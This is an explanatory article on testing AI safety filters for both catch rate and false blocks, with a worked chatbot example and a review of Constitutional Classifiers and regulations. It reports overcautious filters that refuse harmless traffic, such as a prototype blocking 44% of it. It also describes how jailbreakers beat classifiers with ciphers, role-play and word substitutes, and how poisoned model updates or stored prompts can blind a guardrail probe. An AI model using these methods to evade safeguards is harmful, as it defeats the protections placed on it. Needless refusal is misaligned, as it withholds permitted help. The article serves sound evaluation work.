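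A run with no flags can also be informative. If the test predicts that the filter will flag 0.05% of requests, and it flags none of 6,000, the rule of three puts the true rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But such a run can't replace testing on labelled harmful items, because when harm is rare, a filter that misses all of it can have nearly the same flag rate as one that catches all of it.

Public data can be a rough guide to live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the public WildChat dataset. On Claude's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Most operators wouldn't worry about a refusal rate less than half the target, but they might worry about an error of the same size in the other direction.

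### Repeating the test

Any change to the filter, its threshold, the prompt template or the underlying model can invalidate the results. Developers can automate the first five steps and run them before each update goes live. If a provider can change the model without notice, developers should also run the controls continuously.

The repeated test needs harmful items as well as benign ones. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and wants a probe to miss one category of harm. The attack worked for one of three targeted categories, in three of five runs. Neither AUROC nor the check based on stored benign prompts detected the attack, but testing on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did.

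Resetting a threshold can also create a filter that allows almost everything. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored benign prompts with harmful prompts that the probe scored very high. Because the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of stored prompts, those ten raised it to the level of their own scores. The probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Scoring a few labelled harmful prompts after the reset would reveal the problem.

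### One filter through all seven steps

Suppose a garden retailer wants to replace the filter on its chatbot, which serves customers in English and Spanish. The retailer requires a catch rate of at least 80% in each language. The false-block rate may be at most 1% on ordinary questions and 10% on hard benign ones. It estimates that 0.1% of requests are harmful and considers a miss 50 times as bad as a wrong block.

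On the website, the filter gets all 20 controls right. In the phone app, all ten harmful controls reach the model because the app calls it directly. A developer routes the app's requests through the filter and reruns the controls, which all pass.

The test set has 400 harmful and 3,500 benign items. The filter's accuracy is 96.7%, compared with 89.7% for always-allow and 10.3% for always-block. Its Youden's J is 0.77, so the filter clearly isn't one-sided overall. The results by slice are less reassuring:

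| Group | Blocked | Measured rate | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | 190 of 200 | 95% | at least 92% | Pass |
| Harmful, Spanish | 122 of 200 | 61% | at least 55% | Fail |
| Ordinary benign, English | 7 of 1,500 | 0.5% | at most 0.9% | Pass |
| Ordinary benign, Spanish | 5 of 1,500 | 0.3% | at most 0.7% | Pass |
| Hard benign, English | 16 of 250 | 6.4% | at most 9.6% | Pass |
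| Hard benign, Spanish | 14 of 250 | 5.6% | at most 8.6% | Pass |

In a plot of the scores, most of the missed Spanish items fall between 0.3 and the threshold of 0.5. Few benign Spanish questions score above 0.3, so the fault is in the threshold, and the developer lowers it to 0.3 for Spanish. The live system can detect a message's language, so it can apply the right threshold.

The old Spanish items influenced the new threshold, so the developer needs fresh ones for a fair test. The filter now catches 174 of 200 harmful items (87%, with a lower bound of 82%). It blocks 6 of 1,500 ordinary questions (0.4%, with an upper bound of 0.8%) and 15 of 250 hard benign ones (6%, with an upper bound of 9.1%). These results meet every requirement.

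The company has decided to pass requests if the filter is unreachable and block them if its reply is unreadable. But when the developer injects an empty reply, the harmful control request gets through, because the code blocks a request only if the reply contains the word "unsafe". The developer changes the code to pass a request only if the reply is exactly "safe", and keeps a separate rule for an unreachable filter.

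The test results predict a flag rate of about 0.64% on live traffic, assuming that 2% of questions are hard benign ones. In a silent run on 100,000 requests, the filter flags 2,310, or 2.3%. Sampling error in the test could explain a rate of about 1%, but not 2.3%. Staff read the flagged requests and find that 1,690 are harmless questions about weedkiller, more than half of the 3,000 such questions that customers asked during the run. The test set contained almost no weedkiller questions, and the company postpones the release.

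The developer retrains the filter with harmless weedkiller questions and restarts the test from the controls. On fresh items, the filter catches 184 of 200 harmful requests in English (at least 88%) and 171 of 200 in Spanish (at least 81%). It blocks 12 of 300 weedkiller questions (at most 6.4%), and the other groups still pass. A second silent run flags 790 of 100,000 requests, close to the predicted 740.

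About 89 of those 790 requests should be harmful, so the filter would make about eight wrong blocks for each harmful request it catches. The company considers a miss 50 times as bad as a wrong block, so it releases the filter.

### The Constitutional Classifiers record

Anthropic's papers on constitutional classifiers measure both robustness and false-block rates across several versions. They also show why a robustness result should be reported with a false-block rate.

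| Version | Refusals | Results against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, same rules | About 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic | Fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of the attacks |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts |
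| 2026 production version | 0.05% of production traffic | One high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours |

The prototype withstood two months of attacks by invited participants, but it refused 44% of mostly harmless traffic, which makes it unusable as a general chatbot's safeguard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and say they put robustness first. Their improved methods cut refusals about 25-fold under the same rules and also reduced successful attacks. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the improvement on both measures suggests that the new version is better at separating harmful traffic from harmless traffic. However, the attackers had designed their prompts against the prototype, which may have made the new version look more robust than it is.

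The 0.38-point rise amounts to about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic said in its announcement that the rise wasn't statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but the rise may still be real. According to Sharma and colleagues, false blocks rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the overall figure understates the effect on chemists.

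For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% is a rise in refusals among conversations and the 0.05% is a share of queries flagged. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is only about 32%.

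The results against attacks also need confidence bounds. A high-risk vulnerability in this study is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the production version, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older design's rate, we'd expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and we'd see one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The production version is probably more robust, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

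### New attacks and wrong labels

The procedure estimates how a filter handles attacks like those in the test set, but it can't measure the catch rate on attacks that nobody has invented yet. In February 2025, Anthropic put a system with constitutional classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. A test that ended on the fifth day would have given a more favourable result.

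Bug bounties, in which a company pays people to find faults, also depend on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme for Cunningham and colleagues' earlier two-stage system found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Wrong labels can distort a test in either direction. If a share e of the items labelled harmful are really benign, the measured catch rate is

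(1 − e)H + eF.

If 5% of the prompts labeled harmful are actually benign, a perfect filter will appear to catch only 95% of harmful prompts. Labeling errors are a worse problem when the limit on false blocks is strict. If three harmful prompts are mislabeled in a set of 3,000 benign ones, a perfect filter will have a measured false-block rate of 0.1%, and the test will fail to show that it meets a 0.1% limit. Staff should therefore read every prompt on which the filter and the label disagree.

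That review won't find errors that the filter and the label share. If a developer uses one language model to label the test set and a similar one as the filter, both may label a disguised attack harmless, and the test will count the miss as correct. People should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the filter and the label agree. They also have to decide which uses to allow, since a test can't settle that.

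The grading software can also fail. In Anthropic's public test, the language model that graded answers refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Participants could usually rerun the grader, but an evaluator who counted those refusals as safe answers would have overestimated the filter's robustness.

### Requirements in standards and law

A Chinese national standard comes closest to requiring a two-sided test. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, covers generative AI services for the public. It calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The assessor samples at least 300 of each, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. These numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference" and apply to the model's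 refusals, not to a separate filter. The main text requires providers to reassess safety after important model updates.

A filter that blocks everything or allows everything can't pass this test, but the standard uses measured rates without confidence bounds. A model that wrongly refuses 15 of 300 questions passes with a measured rate of exactly 5%, although its true rate could be as high as 7.6%. To show a rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the model could wrongly refuse at most eight of the 300 questions.

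The standard's limits also apply to all subjects together, not to each one. The questions that a model shouldn't refuse cover 13 subjects, including history, ethnicity and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A model could refuse all 20 questions on one subject and still refuse only 4% of the full set of 500. The questions that it should refuse cover political offences such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, so a model can get a good result while blocking speech that other countries consider legitimate.

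The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their automated content moderation. These reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to the text of the rule reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The European Commission says services have had to publish them at least once a year since February 2024. Small companies are mostly exempt, and the rule applies to an AI chatbot only if it is a service covered by the Act.

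The rule sets no minimum and doesn't ask for separate error rates on harmful and benign items. If 2% of posts are harmful, a platform whose filter allows everything could truthfully report 98% accuracy and a 2% error rate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required standard report templates since July 2025, which makes reports easier to compare.

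Britain is developing accuracy standards for tools that detect terrorist content and child sexual abuse online. Ofcom, the regulator, set out its advice to the government in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) and related documents. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favours accreditation through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. Whether this would expose a tool that blocks or allows almost everything depends on whether auditors demand results for both harmful and harmless content.

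An annex to Ofcom's earlier consultation defines the false-positive rate, precision and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). But it describes MCC as a harmonic mean of precision and recall for both classes, when MCC is actually a correlation. On the test set with 2% harmful items, the working filter has an MCC of 0.43, while the harmonic mean of those four rates is 0.54. If a standard set a minimum MCC of 0.5, the filter would therefore fail under the correct definition but pass under Ofcom's.
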